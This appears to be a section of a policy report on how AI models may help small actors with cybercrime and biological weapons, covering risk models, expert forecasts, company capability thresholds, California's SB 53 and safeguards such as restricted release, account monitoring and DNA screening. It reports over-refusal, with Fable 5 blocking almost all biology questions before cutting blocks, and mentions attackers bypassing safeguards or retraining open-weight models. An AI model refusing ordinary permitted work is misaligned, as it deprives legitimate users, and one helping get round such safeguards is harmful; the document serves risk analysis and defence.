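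In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was slightly lower with AI than without. This is partly because Claude's estimates assumed that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. Claude also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. This second effect comes from the estimation method and is unrelated to hacking.

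The human panel had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, a single outlier can shift the average. Suppose eight accept the $8.1 million loss in the invented example, and the ninth expects ten times as many attackers and so a loss of $81 million. The average is then $16.2 million, twice what the other eight expect. In the real results, the average similarly lay above the middle half of the estimates.

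Neither set of tests measures how well an AI can deceive people. The models' largest increase, in email fraud, therefore depends on scores that provide little information about the main skill involved.

The tests have also become too easy for AI models. When SaferAI ran its final simulations in October 2025, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of Cybench given repeated attempts. Once models can solve every task in a test, an estimate tied to that test can't rise any further, even if new models are much better at hacking.

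For these reasons, Murray and colleagues are right to advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who argue about whether AI makes cybercrime "much worse" may find that they agree about the chance of success and differ only over how many new criminals will appear, which police records could help settle. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds that a numerical prediction can visibly fail. If a model predicts ten times the damage and actual losses barely change, the model has to be revised.

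### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Cybercrime produces data every year, but nobody has records of AI-assisted epidemics, so forecasters have to rely much more on judgement. In the largest survey on the subject, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

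The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. If these annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the total risk would be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

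Most of those surveyed thought AI would not pass this test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of leading virologists on it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. People who expected this result in the 2030s were probably imagining AI that was also more capable in other ways. In the laboratory trial described earlier, most beginners still failed when using models from mid-2025. The test turned out to be much easier for AI than the practical work it was meant to represent. But the experts did underestimate the speed of progress, which is worrying.

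In the same survey, the median expert estimated that the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with two kinds of protection in place, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The first was a set of limits on AI models, including safeguards that are hard to bypass and a ban on releasing the most advanced models' files. The second was a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

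None of these figures is an estimate for lone attackers. The question covered any epidemic that people cause, whoever they are.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey conducted in May and June 2026, asked different questions, so it doesn't update the epidemic forecast. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as possible causes. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon less often.

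The same experts expected AI to increase losses from cybercrime. The losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025 came to nearly $21 billion. The experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves fast. Neither the FBI's totals nor these forecasts separate losses caused by individuals from those caused by gangs and states.

### Whom the companies have in mind

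American aviation regulators require that faults which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' capability thresholds describe what a model can do and, in most cases, for whom, but they set no such numerical limit.

The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

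| Company | Lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using known weapons | Standing in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could make a new weapon |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices with a basic relevant background in creating known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
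| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to the expected harm on a severe scale | No second level for these weapons |

The lower thresholds concern someone close to a small actor, but Anthropic and OpenAI define that person mainly by training, and Google DeepMind by resources. A trained virologist working alone with little money would fit Google DeepMind's wording but would not count as a novice under OpenAI's.

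These novices have some scientific training. A science graduate with no laboratory experience is more like the people in the biology trial than the "disturbed loner" in Amodei's essay. If models become able to help people with more training first, a company that acts only once its model can help science graduates should still act before the model can help everyone.

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for hacking if it removes the obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-protected target. The threshold doesn't describe the person using the model, which is sensible because the user's skill matters much less when an agent needs only one instruction.

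Thresholds also need a baseline with a fixed date, so that small increases in risk don't add up unnoticed. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose five successive models each make success 20% more likely than the one before. No single increase looks alarming, but together they make success about 2.5 times as likely.

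### Helping a novice, helping an expert

An AI can help someone make a known weapon by explaining the established steps and catching mistakes, which lowers the skill required. Making a new weapon requires deciding which ideas are worth pursuing when nobody knows the answer. AI help with those decisions would extend what the most skilled people can do. Few more people would become able to cause mass deaths, but the resulting weapons might do more harm. Anthropic's higher threshold covers only weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

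That threshold also covers non-state groups. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading universities. Aum Shinrikyo had that kind of money and some of the training.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is between the two levels. Anthropic treats it as able to help with known weapons but not new ones. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

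A model can be dangerous without reaching the higher threshold. In June, Anthropic wrote that its judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 still did not count as crossing the threshold, because significant help falls short of replacing a rare specialist, which the threshold requires. Anthropic had also revised the threshold two weeks before the launch to better match the danger it had in mind, which makes it harder to compare Mythos 5 with its predecessors.

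Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and Anthropic again decided that it had not crossed the danger threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the company's trials with experts. Each participant had 16 hours for a task about either rare-earth elements or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

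If a working day is eight hours, the experts did 120 hours of work in 16 hours. But much of that work wasn't good enough to use. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was strong at reviewing research and analysing data, but it overrated small variations on existing ideas and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. Agents tested on decisions from real drug laboratories had a similar weakness.

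Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody has explained what score would have changed it. He also doubts that these tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, raises the related concern that most of Anthropic's case depended on trials with people, and that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May. Trials with experts are slow and small, so a company that releases a model every couple of months may struggle to repeat them properly each time.

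It is therefore reasonable to put Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold, but that conclusion depends on the model's poor judgement. Developers are trying to improve its judgement, because poor judgement also makes the model less useful to honest scientists.

### What California's law counts

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that sets out their danger thresholds and protections. The state leaves the choice of thresholds to the companies, so each company's description of a dangerous user gains some legal weight.

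The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition doesn't mention who receives the help, so help given to a lone graduate counts the same as help given to a state laboratory.

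SB 53 also sets a baseline: information from a model doesn't count if anyone could find something substantially similar outside an AI model. OpenAI made a similar defence in the Las Vegas case, saying that ChatGPT had given only public information. This baseline suits single facts better than long projects. A model that corrects someone's mistakes for three months might use only information found in a library, and still help that person develop an ability they wouldn't have gained from the library alone.

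For hacking, the law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That might include agents that choose and attack websites after one short instruction, but perhaps not a criminal who directs every step. None of the break-ins described earlier is known to have caused close to a billion dollars in damage, so ordinary criminal law would have to deal with them either way.

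Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its everyday sense and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. A company can therefore use one definition for its own decisions and another for the regulator.

### Safeguards designed for small actors

The attacker a developer plans for determines how strong its protections must be. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Restrictions that are hard to bypass and precautions against opportunistic theft would probably be enough. For new weapons, the same measures must withstand well-funded groups with skilled staff, which requires much tighter security. A company that plans only for small actors can spend less, but it will be poorly protected if its attackers have more resources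 than it expected.

#### Restricted release

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its strongest models in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable passes some requests to a weaker model. Anyone can use Fable. Organisations working on medicine or computer security can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

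This is well suited to stopping small actors, who seldom have an organisation to apply through, but it protects less against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters, worked at a government laboratory that would have been a natural candidate for access.

Restrictions also hinder honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 started with almost all biology questions blocked because skilled people can make dangerous work look like routine research. The restrictions were aimed partly at states with weapons programmes, not only at novices. In August, Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

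SecureBio uses 542 questions written by specialists to measure how often models answer dangerous questions and how often they refuse harmless ones. It thinks models should refuse a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, answer risky but useful questions only for verified researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions for everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports tests of models from ten developers between early October and early November. Most scores were flat, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A test at launch would have missed that change, and would also miss a safeguard that weakened later.

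#### Account monitoring

A filter checks one request at a time, while monitoring can connect many requests from one account. This matters for long projects, where each question may look harmless on its own. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Monitoring can therefore also catch trained users, whom a threshold for novices leaves out. But it has the weaknesses seen in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI banned an account and its owner had another.

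#### Checks on DNA orders

DNA suppliers can screen orders when a person tries to buy materials, which they need even with perfect instructions. The supplier can check the order and the customer regardless of which AI model gave the advice. Screening works best against known agents, which suppliers can recognise, so it is more effective against novices than against experts designing something new.

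The United States had no general legal requirement for these checks when *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) described the first serious bipartisan bill to create one. Voluntary checks are a weak barrier if some suppliers don't take part, because a buyer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't check.

### Models that anyone can download

Restricted release and account monitoring both depend on the model running on its developer's computers. Once a company publishes a model's files, it can't take them back, watch how people use them or ban anyone.

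Kimi K3, for example, did about as well as the best human participants in the reverse engineering tests described earlier, and anyone can download it.

A developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data before it publishes a model. This protects less than it would for a model that stays on a company's servers, because anyone who has the published files can train the model further.

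Most individuals still lack the computing power to run a model as large as Kimi K3. They can rent it, but the company that owns the computers may be able to see what they do. A small actor who wants complete privacy has to buy hardware or settle for a smaller model. Hardware is likely to get cheaper, and smaller models are likely to become more capable.

An attacker needs only a model that is capable enough and has weak enough protections. If nine developers guard their models well and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, the tenth largely determines what a small actor can do. Anthropic gives this problem as the reason for a major change to its policy in February 2026. As GovAI recounts, earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not protect a model adequately. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do,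 and Anthropic no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't. The argument is coherent, but any developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

SaferAI's models make the pessimistic assumption that attackers have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they have altered an open-weight model. The models' estimates therefore describe the risk before any safeguard takes effect, and can't show how much a particular safeguard would help.

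The experts in the epidemic survey estimated that a package of measures, including keeping the most advanced models closed, would lower their forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%. Capable open-weight models are already in circulation, so keeping models closed is only partly possible. Closed models still tend to be some months ahead, and restricting them allows time for measures that work regardless of who controls the model. For biology, those include DNA screening and faster detection of outbreaks. For hacking, the equivalent is repairing weak systems before anyone can use a downloadable model to exploit them.
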